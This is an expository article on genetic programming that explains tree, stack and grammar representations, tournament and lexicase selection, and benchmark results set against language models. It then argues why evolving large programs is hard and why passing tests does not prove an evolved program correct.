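# Why genetic programming struggles to evolve large software, and why passing tests does not show that an evolved program does what was intended

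## How genetic programming writes and scores a program

Genetic programming (GP) produces computer programs by variation and selection. A user supplies building blocks, such as arithmetic operations and input variables, and a way of scoring any program made from them, usually a list of inputs with the correct output for each. The user doesn't have to specify in advance what the finished program should look like. The computer assembles a population of random programs, runs them, picks the better ones as parents, and fills the next population with altered copies of those parents. It repeats this until a program scores perfectly or time runs out.

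GP is one kind of program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a statement of what it should do. Older methods use theorem proving to derive a program from a formal statement, and newer ones use a language model to write it from a description in English. GP normally works only from the examples.

Alan Turing suggested evolving programs in 1950, but Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf (2021), in *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms*, date the first genetic programming paper to 1985, when Nichael Cramer evolved short programs in a language of his own. Langdon, in *Genetic Programming entries for Nichael Lynn Cramer*, notes that Cramer's first attempt at such a language, which represented a program as a list of statements, caused problems when he combined parts of two programs. He switched to programs shaped like trees, swapped whole branches between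 them, and evolved a routine for multiplication. John Koza published his own tree-based method in 1989, and his 1992 book *Genetic Programming* established the field. Helmuth and Spector (2015), in *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, note that the book already stated the goal of automating human programming.

Whether that ambition can lead to software people would rely on depends on two questions. The first is whether variation and selection can find large programs or only short ones. The second is whether passing all its tests shows that an evolved program is right. These questions are separate, since a method might build enormous programs that pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

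### The loop

In a task called Smallest, a program must print the smallest of four given integers. The task is one of 29 beginners' exercises that Helmuth and Spector collected as a benchmark for program synthesis. In *Detailed Problem Descriptions for General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, Helmuth and Spector (2015) specify 100 examples for scoring each program. Five are always the same, including (0, 0, 0, 0) and (99, 100, 99, 100). A random generator supplies the other 95 from the range −100 to 100, and in a set number of these, three or all four of the integers are equal. The search has 76 building blocks, including loops, logical operators and many others that the task doesn't require, because Helmuth and Spector wanted to avoid giving away the answer through the choice of parts.

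A run starts with programs put together at random from these blocks, nearly all of them useless. One might always print the third input, and another might add the first input to itself. The computer runs each program on every example and records how far off the output is. It then chooses parents, favouring programs that did well, and makes children from them by mutation or crossover. Mutation copies one parent and replaces or adds a random piece of code. Crossover combines pieces of two parents. The children become the new population, and the cycle repeats. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, stress that the process is random throughout and can never guarantee a result.

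Settings vary considerably between systems. In *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI*, Hernandez, Chang and colleagues (2026) fitted formulas to data using a population of 500 programs over 50 generations, with about 80% of children made by crossover and 20% by mutation. They discarded any program with more than 100 nodes. Such caps are common in GP because programs tend to grow during a run, which is known as bloat. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 programs for 1,200 generations on general programming tasks without crossover, so mixing two parents is evidently optional.

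Genetic programming can require many program executions even for a simple task. In Helmuth and Spector's experiments on Smallest, which a student can program in a minute, the computer ran 1,000 programs per generation on 100 examples each for up to 200 generations, a total of as many as 20 million executions.

### Trees, stacks and grammars

Random edits would break most ordinary source code, since one misplaced bracket stops a program from running. GP systems therefore store programs in forms that can still run after such edits.

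The classic way to represent a program is as a syntax tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs or constants at the leaves. For Smallest, with inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, a correct tree is `min(min(a, b), min(c, d))`, which has one "min" at the root, another on each of the two branches below, and the four inputs as leaves. Subtree crossover picks a random point in each of two parents and replaces the branch below the first point with a copy of the branch below the second. Subtree mutation replaces a branch with a randomly generated one. Four of the seven nodes in this tree are leaves, and leaves are usually the majority, so picking crossover points purely at random would mostly swap one variable for another. Koza's widely used remedy was to pick an operation 90% of the time.

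Grafting branches at random works only if any branch fits in any place. Tree systems commonly achieve this by having every operation take and return the same type of value, and by redefining operations that could crash, so that division by zero, for example, returns 1. The drawback is that GP usually works in a small special-purpose language and, as Poli and colleagues point out, seldom in the general languages people use for software.

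PushGP takes another route. It evolves programs in Push, a language made for GP, which keeps a separate stack of values for each data type. An instruction takes its arguments from the top of the relevant stack and puts its result back there. If the stack holds too few values, the computer skips the instruction, so a badly placed instruction does no harm beyond wasting space. A Push program for Smallest can read:

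`a b INTEGER.MIN c d INTEGER.MIN INTEGER.MIN`

Suppose the inputs are 7, 2, 9 and 4. The first two go onto the integer stack, and the first INTEGER.MIN replaces them with 2. Then 9 and 4 go on top, and the second INTEGER.MIN replaces that pair with 4. The stack now holds 2 and 4, and the third INTEGER.MIN replaces them with 2. Printing the result takes one more instruction, for a total of eight, which is also the size of the shortest solution Helmuth and Spector obtained.

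Neither form yields code that a working programmer would want to maintain. Grammar-guided GP comes closer, because it builds programs from the rules of a grammar and can aim at a language such as Python. Sobania and colleagues work through a version in which each program is stored as a list of numbers, beginning 12, 25, 30, 42. The grammar starts with a skeleton of a Python function that has two gaps, one for a statement and one for the value to return. It offers five kinds of statement. To choose among them the system divides the first number, 12, by five and takes the remainder, 2; counting from zero, that selects "assign a value to an integer variable". There are seven integer variables, and 25 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by seven, which selects `int5`. The next two numbers, 30 and 42, each select `min` from four possible kinds of integer expression, one inside the other. After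 fifteen numbers all the gaps are full and the body of the function reads:

```
int5 = min(min(int1, int2), min(int3, int4))
return int5
```

A sixteenth number is left over and has no effect. The numbers can also run out while gaps remain, which makes the program invalid. Many grammar-guided systems avoid this by evolving the tree of grammar choices directly.

Sobania and colleagues found 54 papers that tested GP on the 29 exercises. Of these, 37 used stack-based GP, mostly with Push, and 12 used grammars. The other five used linear GP or another method. In linear GP, a program is a list of instructions that read and write numbered registers, much like assembly code.

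### Choosing the parents

The examples that a search uses to score programs are its training cases. Fitness is the score used to choose which programs become parents. In the simplest scheme, it is the summed error, which is the distance between the program's output and the correct output, added up over all the training cases. For numbers, the distance is usually the difference between the two outputs. For text, it is usually the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other. For some tasks, an answer scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, which is how Helmuth and Spector score Smallest.

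Tournament selection draws a few programs from the population at random and makes the one with the best total a parent. Lexicase selection shuffles the training cases and compares programs on one case at a time, without computing a total. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then only the best of those on the second, and so on until one program is left or the cases run out. If several programs remain, it picks one at random. It reshuffles the cases for each new parent.

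The two methods can disagree completely. Here are three invented programs for Smallest with their errors on three invented cases, counting the plain numerical difference as the error:

| Program | Inputs 3, 9, 3, 8 (answer 3) | Inputs 5, 7, 11, 10 (answer 5) | Inputs 9, 12, 3, 6 (answer 3) | Summed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: always returns 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q: `min(a, b)` | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
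| R: `min(c, d)` | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In tournaments between two different programs, P beats both of the others and R beats Q. P therefore becomes the parent two times in three, R one time in three, and Q never, even though P ignores its inputs and gets nothing right. Under lexicase selection P is never chosen, because on each case at least one other program beats it. If the shuffle puts case 1 first, Q and R both survive it and the next case decides between them. If the shuffle puts any other case first, that case alone decides. Q and R, which both contain part of the answer, each become the parent half the time.

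The example depends on how errors are scored. If each case were scored only as right or wrong, P would have a total error of 3 and Q and R would have 1 each, so a tournament would pass over P too. But the problem with totals is not limited to this example. In *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017) argue that an average treats all cases as equally informative, although some are much harder than others. They add that a program that alone solves a hard case may contain part of the solution. They computed the chance of selecting each program in a population of five, using four cases. One program tied for the best average error, and tournaments of two chose it 28% of the time, but lexicase selection never chose it. The program that lexicase selection chose most often, 33% of the time, had a worse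 average and won only 12% of the tournaments.

Lexicase selection takes more computing time because, in the worst case, it has to compare every program on every case for each parent it picks. The extra time has mostly been worth it for program synthesis, and PushGP now usually uses variants of the method.

### What counts as success

Crossing Q with R can replace the leaf *b* in Q with the whole of R, which produces the child `min(a, min(c, d))`. This child has zero error on all three cases in the table, so the search would stop and return it as the solution. But it is wrong because it never reads *b*. For the inputs 9, 1, 7 and 8, it returns 7.

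To catch such programs, the experimenter runs the finished program on held-out cases, which are examples not used in the search. A program generalises if it is correct on these as well as on the training cases. A real experiment would soon expose this particular mistake, because *b* is the smallest number in roughly a quarter of random quadruples and 100 training cases would include many of them. Mistakes that affect only rare inputs are harder to catch.

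Helmuth and Spector count a run as successful only if its program makes no error on any training or held-out case. The Smallest problem has 1,000 held-out cases. Because every run is random, the usual measure is the success rate, the share of independent runs that succeed. The 2025 PushGP experiments described above follow the same rule, with up to 200 training cases, 2,000 held-out cases and 100 runs for each task. Older figures need some care because Sobania and colleagues found papers that counted success on the training cases alone, and others that did not say which cases they had used.

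### Functions and components

Smallest is a single function that takes four numbers, returns one, and keeps no memory of earlier calls. According to Sobania and colleagues, most evolutionary program synthesis stays at this level and leaves class hierarchies and the general architecture to human programmers. They do not regard the benchmark exercises as toys, because functions in real software are also short, often a few lines with a loop or two, and a system that could write them reliably would be useful in practice.

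That is a fair defence of the benchmarks, but software is more than a collection of correct functions. A software component consists of several parts that work together, often with some internal state, behind an interface that other code relies on. In a theatre's booking system, for example, the component that manages seats might have one routine that reserves a seat, another that releases it and a third that lists the free ones, all sharing a record of what is taken. The correct output of the third routine depends on every earlier call to the other two. If the releasing routine fails to update the record, the error appears in the list rather than in the routine that caused it. A test therefore has to be a sequence of calls rather than a single input paired with a single output.

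Complete programs are larger still. *SpecFirst* (2026) tests AI coding agents by having them rebuild 200 command-line programs, including the database engine SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agents work from each program's documentation and a copy that they can run but not read. There are 248,853 hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program, and on average they exercise about 80% of a program's lines of code. By comparison, the problem Smallest has 1,000 held-out cases for a solution eight instructions long.

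## The size of the programs evolved so far

Most of the evidence on program size comes from two suites of programming exercises, published in 2015 and 2021. On the standard benchmarks, the shortest working programs that PushGP has found range from four to 52 instructions. The exercise called Smallest is one of the easier ones in its suite, but its eight-instruction solution isn't unusually short.

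### Beginners' exercises

Helmuth and Spector took 23 of their 29 problems from iJava, an interactive textbook for introductory computer science. The other six came from IntroClass, a collection of student assignments that researchers compiled to test bug-repair software. The easiest problem is probably Number IO, in which the program adds an integer to a decimal number and prints the sum. In Double Letters, the program prints text with every letter doubled and every exclamation mark tripled. In Grade, it receives four thresholds and a student's score, and prints a sentence with the right letter grade. The most demanding is Word Stats, in which the program reads a file and prints the number of words of each length, the number of sentences, and the average sentence length.

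Most problems come with 100 to 200 training cases and 1,000 to 2,000 held-out cases. A PushGP run can use 5 to 60 million program executions, depending on the problem. Besides the examples, the search is helped by building blocks that include constants suited to the task. For Grade, these are the five letter grades and the fixed parts of the output sentence. For Scrabble Score, they include a table of letter values.

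In the first experiments, Helmuth and Spector ran PushGP 100 times on each of 29 problems. It solved 13 of them at least once with tournament selection and 22 with lexicase selection. They then shortened the successful programs with a procedure that deletes instructions as long as the results on the training cases stay the same, and recorded the smallest program for each problem. These ranged from four instructions for Mirror Image, which asks whether one list is the reverse of another, to 52 for Grade. The system allowed much longer programs, with a size limit between 200 and 1,000 instructions.

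Success rates fell quickly as solution size increased. Lexicase selection solved seven problems in more than 40 of 100 runs each, and all seven have a known solution of ten instructions or fewer. On six other problems, whose smallest known solutions have 20 instructions or more, it succeeded in between one and seven runs. Some of those solutions may be longer than necessary, because when only two runs succeed, there are only two programs to shorten. Problems with short solutions can also be hard to solve. Sum of Squares has a seven-instruction solution, but only six runs found a correct program.

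Even at a length of five instructions, trying every possible program would exceed PushGP's budget. The Number IO problem has 50 building blocks, so there are 312.5 million sequences of five, and running them all on its 25 training cases would take more than 7 billion executions. PushGP used at most 5 million executions per run, and 98 of 100 runs succeeded.

### What later systems added

For their 2021 survey, Sobania and colleagues collected the success rates that other researchers had reported on these problems and took the median for each. Number IO came out at 96%, Smallest at 78%, Mirror Image at 71.5% and Median, which is the middle one of three integers, at 62%. These are the four highest. For 15 of the 29 problems the median was below 10%, and three had no reported solution at all: Word Stats, Collatz Numbers and Wallis Pi. In Collatz Numbers the program counts the terms of a well-known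 integer sequence, and in Wallis Pi it multiplies out the first *n* terms of a product that approaches π/4. (A hill-climbing method from outside GP has solved Collatz Numbers.)

These medians combine results from strong and weak systems. On Mirror Image, stack-based systems had a median close to 100%, while grammar-guided ones mostly failed. On Vector Average, where the program averages a list of numbers, the median was around 70% for stack-based systems and below 10% for grammar-guided ones. Part of such a gap can come from the functions available to each system. A grammar that includes Python's ready-made functions for reversing, summing and rounding makes both problems simple, and Sobania and colleagues recommend that researchers give systems a similar set of functions before comparing them.

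The best results are a fairer measure of progress. *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis* (Sobania, Petke and colleagues, 2024) gathers recent figures for PushGP and a grammar-guided system. The PushGP figures below come from runs with down-sampled lexicase selection, which scores each generation on a random sample of the training cases and uses the saved executions to run more generations. Each success figure is the number of successful runs out of 100.

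| Problem | Smallest solution in 2015 (Push instructions) | PushGP with lexicase, 2015 | PushGP with down-sampled lexicase | Grammar-guided GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number IO | 5 | 98 | 99 | 83 |
| Vector Average | 7 | 16 | 97 | 0 |
| Smallest | 8 | 81 | 98 | 73 |
| X-Word Lines | 15 | 8 | 91 | 0 |
| Double Letters | 20 | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| Digits | 20 | 7 | 28 | 0 |
| For Loop Index | 21 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
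| Small or Large | 27 | 5 | 22 | 9 |
| Even Squares | 37 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Grade | 52 | 4 | 2 | 31 |

PushGP became far more reliable on several problems, including Double Letters, but it made no progress on the two with the longest known solutions. The number of solved problems rose only from 22 to 25. So PushGP improved mainly by finding short programs more often. However, the grammar-guided system solved the Grade problem in 31 runs, so a program's length in Push is evidently only a rough guide to how hard the task is in another language.

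### A harder suite

By 2021 some of the original problems had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one system from another, and a few seemed too hard to solve. A second suite offered 25 new problems, taken from the programming-challenge websites Code Wars and Project Euler, the yearly puzzle calendar Advent of Code, and undergraduate homework. Every problem has a few hand-picked edge cases and a million random inputs. The recommended set-up gives each run 200 training cases, 2,000 held-out cases and a budget of 60 million program executions, with the same rule for success as before.

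The new suite is hard partly because its creators, who considered more than 75 problems, left out any that PushGP solved in over 60% of runs. Low scores on the remaining problems were therefore to be expected and do not show a drop in performance.

With ordinary lexicase selection, PushGP solved 13 of the 25 problems. The smallest solution to each had between nine and 33 instructions. The longest of these was for Coin Sums, in which the program makes up an amount of money from the fewest American coins. Down-sampling raised the number of problems solved to 17, according to figures used in Sobania and colleagues' 2024 comparison. It also raised the number of successful runs out of 100 from 2 to 39 for Coin Sums and from 25 to 74 for Fizz Buzz, a familiar interview question in which the program replaces multiples of 3 and 5 with words. But seven of the 17 problems were solved in five or fewer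 of the 100 runs.

The eight problems that PushGP still missed are ordinary. They include three that a programmer could solve in a few lines: adding up a bill after discounts (Shopping List), reversing every word of five or more letters (Spin Words), and computing the straight-line distance between two points (Vector Distance).

### Language models on the same exercises

Language models are a useful check on whether the exercises themselves are hard. In June 2023, for the same comparison, Sobania and colleagues gave the descriptions of all 54 problems to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on a language model. They collected 100 suggestions per problem and ran most of them on 1,000 test cases. Copilot solved 46 problems at least once, against 42 for PushGP with down-sampling. It was also much more consistent, with a significantly higher success rate than the GP systems on 28 problems,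 while PushGP was significantly ahead on three. Copilot's first suggestion was correct on 31 of the 46 problems.

However, Copilot read an English description, while PushGP saw only examples. For the problem Checksum, the description lists every step: add up the character codes, take the remainder after division by 64, add the code for a space, and convert the result to a character. Copilot got this right 89 times out of 100, and PushGP 18 times. In their earlier survey, Sobania and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect even an experienced programmer to work out those steps from examples alone.

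Copilot's training data may also have included published solutions. To test whether Copilot depended on them, Sobania and colleagues changed the description of the Vector Average problem to require a different rounding rule, an extra multiplication and a yes-or-no answer. Copilot still produced a correct program. This is weak evidence, from a single altered problem, that Copilot could do more than repeat stored solutions.

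In 2025, Hernandez and colleagues made a closer comparison on the second suite between PushGP and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They prompted GPT-4o with examples, a description, or both, while PushGP always worked from examples. Each system had 100 attempts per problem, first with 200 training cases and then with 50, and the usual rule for success applied to both systems.

The numbers of problems solved at least once, out of 25, were as follows:

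| System | 200 training cases | 50 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, description only | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, both | 18 | 18 |

PushGP and GPT-4o performed similarly when given only examples. Both solved ten of the problems, and among these PushGP was significantly better on five and GPT-4o on four. This is the study's strongest result for GP because both systems had the same information.

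But counting a problem as solved after one success overstates PushGP's reliability. With 200 cases, six of the 17 problems it solved had between one and three successful runs in 100, and only five had 50 or more. GPT-4o with both kinds of information reached 50 or more on 14 of the 18 it solved. A user could rely on a single GPT-4o query to get a working program for most of those 14, but might need dozens of PushGP runs to get one for any of the six.

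The effort per attempt also differed greatly. PushGP scored each generation on a quarter of the training cases, so with 200 cases, a full run of 1,000 programs over 1,200 generations took 60 million program executions. GPT-4o wrote one program per query and could not test it, but training the model had taken an enormous amount of computation. Hernandez and colleagues list equal computing resources as one of their conditions for a fair comparison, but left it for future work.

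Cutting the examples to 50 did not change the number of problems that GPT-4o solved when it had a description. PushGP lost four problems and gained one, but it had solved each of the four in three runs or fewer, so the change in its total could easily be luck. The success rates are more informative. Find Pair, where the program picks out the two numbers in a list that add up to a target, fell from 19 successes to 6, and Fizz Buzz fell from 82 to 66, while Fuel Cost and Substitution Cipher rose slightly. Some of the losses may come from a smaller search rather than from missing information, because a quarter of the examples means a quarter of the executions if the population and the number of generations stay the same.

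Hernandez and colleagues conclude that neither approach dominates, since PushGP and GPT-4o together solved 23 problems, five of which only PushGP solved. The Copilot results weaken that conclusion, because Copilot had already solved three of those five, including Indices of Substring in 82 of 100 attempts. Copilot had also solved the two problems that neither PushGP nor GPT-4o solved, Leaders in 67 attempts and Vector Distance in 79. Together, Copilot and GPT-4o solved every problem except Bouncing Balls and Dice Game, each of which PushGP solved in at most three of 100 runs. The language models in these experiments are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones would achieve.

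### Counting in lines of code

A program's length in Push instructions is hard to compare with the length of ordinary software. The eight-instruction solution to Smallest is equivalent to one line of Python, and a person could solve Grade, which took 52 instructions, in about ten lines. Grammar-guided GP produces Python directly, so its programs can be measured in lines. For eight of the problems, Sobania and colleagues compared the evolved Python with Copilot's. On Fizz Buzz, the median evolved program had around 30 lines and the median Copilot program around nine.

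The longer programs were not more capable. Genetic programming solved Fizz Buzz in 62 of 100 runs, and Copilot solved it in 89 of 100 attempts. Sobania and colleagues print one evolved solution to Scrabble Score that passes every test, and describe it as bloated and hard to read. Its main loop runs over a nested expression that fills eight lines. An evolved program's line count therefore overstates how much the program does, unless someone has first removed the surplus code.

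In *Going Back to our Roots* (2005), Timmis, Amos and colleagues gave a higher estimate, that useful applications of GP were limited to programs about as complex as 50 to 250 lines of code. They argued that for anything larger, people had to engineer a modular structure into the solution themselves. This was a position paper, and they gave no measurements to support the estimate.

The estimate also covers a wider field than the benchmarks do. The successes that Timmis and colleagues had in mind included electronic circuits, spacecraft antennas, and applications in particle physics and bankruptcy prediction. A circuit design or a formula can have many elements without any of the loops, text handling and mixed data types that the benchmark exercises call for. An approximate answer may also be useful in those fields, whereas a benchmark program has to be right on every case. The estimate is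 therefore compatible with the benchmark record. But even a program at the upper end of the estimate would be a small file in a modern software project.

### A pocket calculator

All 54 exercises are single functions that keep no state between calls. Spector (2013) attempted something closer to a software component in *The calculator problem and the evolutionary synthesis of arbitrary software*, a workshop talk on evolving a pocket calculator with PushGP. Spector's long-term aim was to evolve "arbitrary software" such as web browsers, word processors and accounting systems, and the talk raises the possibility that evolution could one day surpass the most ambitious products of human engineers.

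A calculator is much smaller than a web browser, but it has the same awkward features. Each key is a separate way into the program, and its effect depends on what the user pressed before it. So Spector's tests were sequences of key presses, each with the number the display should show and an error flag. Pressing 2 and then 3 should display 23. Pressing 3, plus and 4 should display 4, because the user hasn't pressed equals yet. Pressing 3 + 9 − 5 = should display 7, and dividing by zero should display 0 and raise the error flag.

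An ordinary Push program runs once from beginning to end, so Spector needed a way to give it many entry points and a memory. The computer first runs the evolved program once, during which the program can attach labels, called tags, to pieces of its own code. The computer then clears the stacks. After that, each key press runs the piece of code whose tag is closest to the tag for that key. The stacks keep their contents between presses, which gives the calculator its memory. The top of the stack for decimal numbers is the display, and the top of the stack for true-or-false values is the error flag.

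Spector reported that GP "fails miserably" with this arrangement alone. The task needed large programs, and the system had to let them grow without filling up with useless code. Spector then replaced the usual branch-swapping with an operator that steps through both parents as plain sequences, switching between them at random, and then repairs any unbalanced brackets. The search still failed, though less badly. One remaining difficulty was the summed score. Digit keys and arithmetic keys call for quite different behaviour, and the kind of test with the most cases had too much influence on the total.

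Lexicase selection does not sum a program's errors across tests, and with it PushGP finally evolved calculators that passed some reasonably large sets of tests, but they did not generalise. One of Spector's programs handled the key sequences in its training cases and went wrong on others, which made it useless as a calculator. It is also the clearest early example of both difficulties, because the search had to be rebuilt twice before it could find a program large enough to pass the tests, and passing them did not show that the program worked.

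Spector himself concluded that evolving arbitrary software "is hard!", and the next targets were more modest: scoring ten-pin bowling, the Unix word-counting program wc, and exercises from introductory courses. The exercises became the 2015 suite. Bowling went into the second suite, and PushGP has failed on it in every set of 100 runs described here. In a 2020 article, *Automatic Programming: The Open Issue?*, Spector and Michael O'Neill had no doubt that the field needed more benchmarks, and they wanted ones that would test how well systems scale, generalise and adapt.

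## Why the search is seldom led to a long program

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so a search can test only a tiny share of the long ones. Selection could still build a long program in small steps if every half-finished program scored better than a useless one. On many programming tasks, half-finished programs score no better, so the search depends mostly on chance.

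### Counting programs

With 100 instructions to choose from, there are 10,000 possible programs of length two, 10^20 of length ten and 10^100 of length 50. A computer that tested a billion programs a second would need about 3,000 years to test every program of length ten, and no computer could test every program of length 50.

A hundred is a realistic number. In *PSB2*, the second benchmark suite, Helmuth and Kelly (2021) gave PushGP between 79 and 184 instructions, inputs and constants, depending on the problem. Each of their runs examined up to 300,000 programs, and each of the 2025 PushGP runs examined up to 1.2 million.

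In the Fuel Cost problem, a program must divide each number in a list by 3, round down, subtract 2 and add up the results. PushGP had 117 building blocks for it, and the smallest known solution has nine instructions. There are about 4 × 10^18 sequences of that length. If only one of them worked, 300,000 random guesses would have about a one in 14 trillion chance of finding it, yet half of Helmuth and Kelly's runs succeeded. The smallest known solution to Coin Sums is one of about 10^64 sequences of its length, and PushGP still solved that problem in two of 100 runs. So either working programs are far more common than one per task, or selection leads the search towards them. Both are true, to a degree that varies a great deal from task to task.

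### How rare working programs are

A task usually has many solutions. For example, a working Push program plus an instruction that does nothing is another working program. Density, the share of all possible programs that work, is therefore a better measure of difficulty than the number of solutions.

Allowing longer programs makes solutions easier to find only up to a point, as Langdon explains in a tutorial based on *Foundations of Genetic Programming*, a book written with Riccardo Poli. Above a certain length, the share of programs that compute any given function stops changing. The number of solutions still grows exponentially with length, but so does the number of failures.

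One of Langdon's examples is a machine with a single bit of memory. It has four instructions: set the bit to 0, set it to 1, flip it, and leave it alone. The input is the bit's starting value and the output is its final value. Once a program sets the bit to 0 or 1, the input is lost. Half of the instructions do this, so only about one in a thousand programs of length ten still depends on its input. Almost half of long programs always output 0 and almost half always output 1, and adding more instructions doesn't change this split.

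Most GP systems don't lose information this badly, because every leaf of a tree-shaped program can read an input again. The share of programs that compute each function still settles as programs get longer. A random tree has about an even chance of having a leaf near its root, so a few inputs tend to dominate the output. Functions that depend equally on every input, such as parity (whether the number of 1s is even), need bushier trees and are rarer. On some machines, the shares settle only once programs are exponentially long in the size of the memory, so there the result is little guide to programs of ordinary length.

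Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, measured how density affects the length of a search. The evolved programs had to sort lists of numbers, and were written in a small language with two kinds of statement: a loop, and a "compare and swap" that puts two list entries in order. Each generation had 20 programs, and the best four became parents. Stimpson made the task harder by giving programs more variables. At each setting, Stimpson generated random programs to estimate the share that could sort, and ran evolution 1,000 times to find the median number of generations it needed.

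With two variables, about one random program in 760 worked, and evolution took 242 generations. With 20 variables, about one in 474,000 worked, and evolution took 10,580 generations. The density of working programs therefore fell by a factor of about 620, while the number of generations rose by a factor of 44. Stimpson's rule of thumb is that the number of generations grows slightly faster than 1/√D, where D is the density. Growth at exactly 1/√D would give a factor of 25 here. Experiments with parity, using tree-shaped programs and a population of 1,000, roughly fitted the same rule, though over a narrow range.

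Random sampling needs 1/D attempts on average. The square root lets evolution succeed in fewer attempts only when solutions are rare. In 242 generations of 20 programs each, evolution tested about 4,800 programs, while random sampling would have needed about 760. With 20 variables, evolution tested about 210,000 programs, a little under half of what random sampling would need.

Stimpson then estimated what the rule would mean for longer programs. The estimate imagines a language with only ten possible statements and assumes that the number of working programs grows as the square root of the number of possible ones:

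| Statements needed | Possible programs | Density of working programs | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10^20 | 10^−10 | 10^5 |
| 40 | 10^40 | 10^−20 | 10^10 |
| 80 | 10^80 | 10^−40 | 10^20 |
| 160 | 10^160 | 10^−80 | 10^40 |

Each doubling of the length squares the number of generations. Stimpson notes that a competent programmer could write a program of 160 statements in a day or two. The assumption about working programs is the weak point, because it comes from three-statement sorting programs with varying numbers of variables. Nobody has measured the density of solutions to tasks that need 160 statements, and nobody could measure it by sampling if it is anywhere near these values.

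Density is also not enough to predict how long a search will take. Stimpson repeated the sorting task in two lower-level languages, where programs had to build loops from jumps and counters. The first language kept the compare-and-swap statement, and the second split it into two statements, a comparison and a swap. With two variables, working programs were 80 times rarer in the second language, yet evolution took about as long in both, 30,101 generations in the first and 34,934 in the second. Evolution tried about 600,000 programs in the first language, where random sampling would need about 390,000, and about 700,000 in the second, where random sampling would need 31 million.

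Stimpson's tentative explanation is that a single compare-and-swap slightly improves the order of a list, even without a loop. A mutation that overwrites part of a nearly finished loop with another compare-and-swap can therefore raise the score. Selection then favours programs that have lost part of the loop, even though sorting depends on it.

Tasks with independent parts are at the other extreme. In another of Stimpson's experiments, a "program" was a list of *n* numbers between 1 and *p*, and its score was how many of them equalled *p*. With ten numbers and *p* = 2,000, only one list in 10^33 is correct. Evolution took 268,494 generations, while the square-root rule predicts about 3 × 10^16. This was only 12 times as many generations as it took with two numbers, where one list in four million is correct. For a fixed *p*, the number of generations grew roughly as *n* ln *n*.

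This growth rate follows from the average wait for each improvement. Suppose *k* of the numbers are still wrong. A random change to one number has a *k*/(*np*) chance of correcting a wrong one, so the next improvement takes *np*/*k* changes on average. Adding the waits from *k* = *n* down to *k* = 1 gives *np*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), which grows as *np* ln *n*. For ten numbers up to 2,000, the total is about 58,600 changes. The huge search space is not an obstacle here because each correct number raises the score, so selection keeps it while the search works on the others.

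### Smallest and Checksum

One real programming task with this property is Smallest, in which a program prints the smallest of four integers. Sobania and colleagues point out that every "min" added in the right place raises the score. The following sequence shows how that can happen in Push. It assumes four different integers in random order, shortens INTEGER.MIN to MIN and leaves out the instruction that prints the result.

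| Program | Output | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | *a* | 25% |
| `b a` | *a* | 25% |
| `b a MIN` | smaller of *a* and *b* | 50% |
| `c b a MIN` | smaller of *a* and *b* | 50% |
| `c b a MIN MIN` | smallest of *a*, *b* and *c* | 75% |
| `d c b a MIN MIN` | smallest of *a*, *b* and *c* | 75% |
| `d c b a MIN MIN MIN` | smallest of all four | 100% |

Each row adds one instruction to the row above, and no addition lowers the score. The benchmark's 76 building blocks can form about 15 trillion sequences of seven instructions, but the search only has to find one new instruction at a time.

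Checksum has no such path. The program receives a text and has to turn it into a single character. Sobania and colleagues wrote a reference solution in Python and recorded its variables at each step for the input "ProgSys":

| Operation | Value afterwards |
|---|---|
| Convert each character to its numerical code | 80, 114, 111, 103, 83, 121, 115 |
| Add up the codes | 727 |
| Take the remainder after division by 64 | 23 |
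| Add the code for a space, which is 32 | 55 |
| Convert the result to a character | "7" |

The first operation is a loop that handles one character at a time, so the full trace has twelve steps. The variable that will hold the answer stays at 0 for the first eight steps, then becomes 727, 23 and 55. These are numbers, but the training cases list only characters. If the score depends only on whether the final character is right, a program that stops after any of the first eleven steps gets no credit. Selection then doesn't favor a program that computes the sum correctly, so the next mutation may destroy that part. Sobania and colleagues call Checksum a needle-in-a-haystack problem, meaning that chance largely decides whether the search finds a solution, because no partial solution scores noticeably better than other programs.

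The original benchmark is a little more generous than this. It requires the program to print "Check sum is" followed by the character. Helmuth and Spector score the printed text by its edit distance from the correct text, and separately score the last character by the difference between its code and the correct one. The first score helps the search find the phrase, but the second can mislead it about the character. The correct code always lies between 32 and 95. If those codes are equally common, a program that ignores its input and always prints a question mark, code 63, is off by 16 on average. A program that does everything right except for adding 32 is off by 32 every time, which is twice the error of the useless program. Lexicase selection wouldn't favor the nearly finished program, because the question mark is at least as close to the correct character in every case.

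Some systems have still solved Checksum, with a best success rate of 56% in the survey, although the median was zero. The need for loops or type conversions doesn't fully explain which tasks are hard. Small or Large only requires a program to print "small" for numbers below 1,000 and "large" for those from 2,000 up. It needs no loop or arithmetic, but its median success rate was 6%.

Helmuth and Spector give more direct evidence that the scoring matters. In the X-Word Lines problem, a program must reprint a text with a given number of words on each line. They found no solutions when they scored programs by edit distance alone, but found some after adding two more scores, one for the number of line breaks and another for the number of words on each line. The task and the language were the same, but the added scores could give credit to programs that broke lines in roughly the right places.

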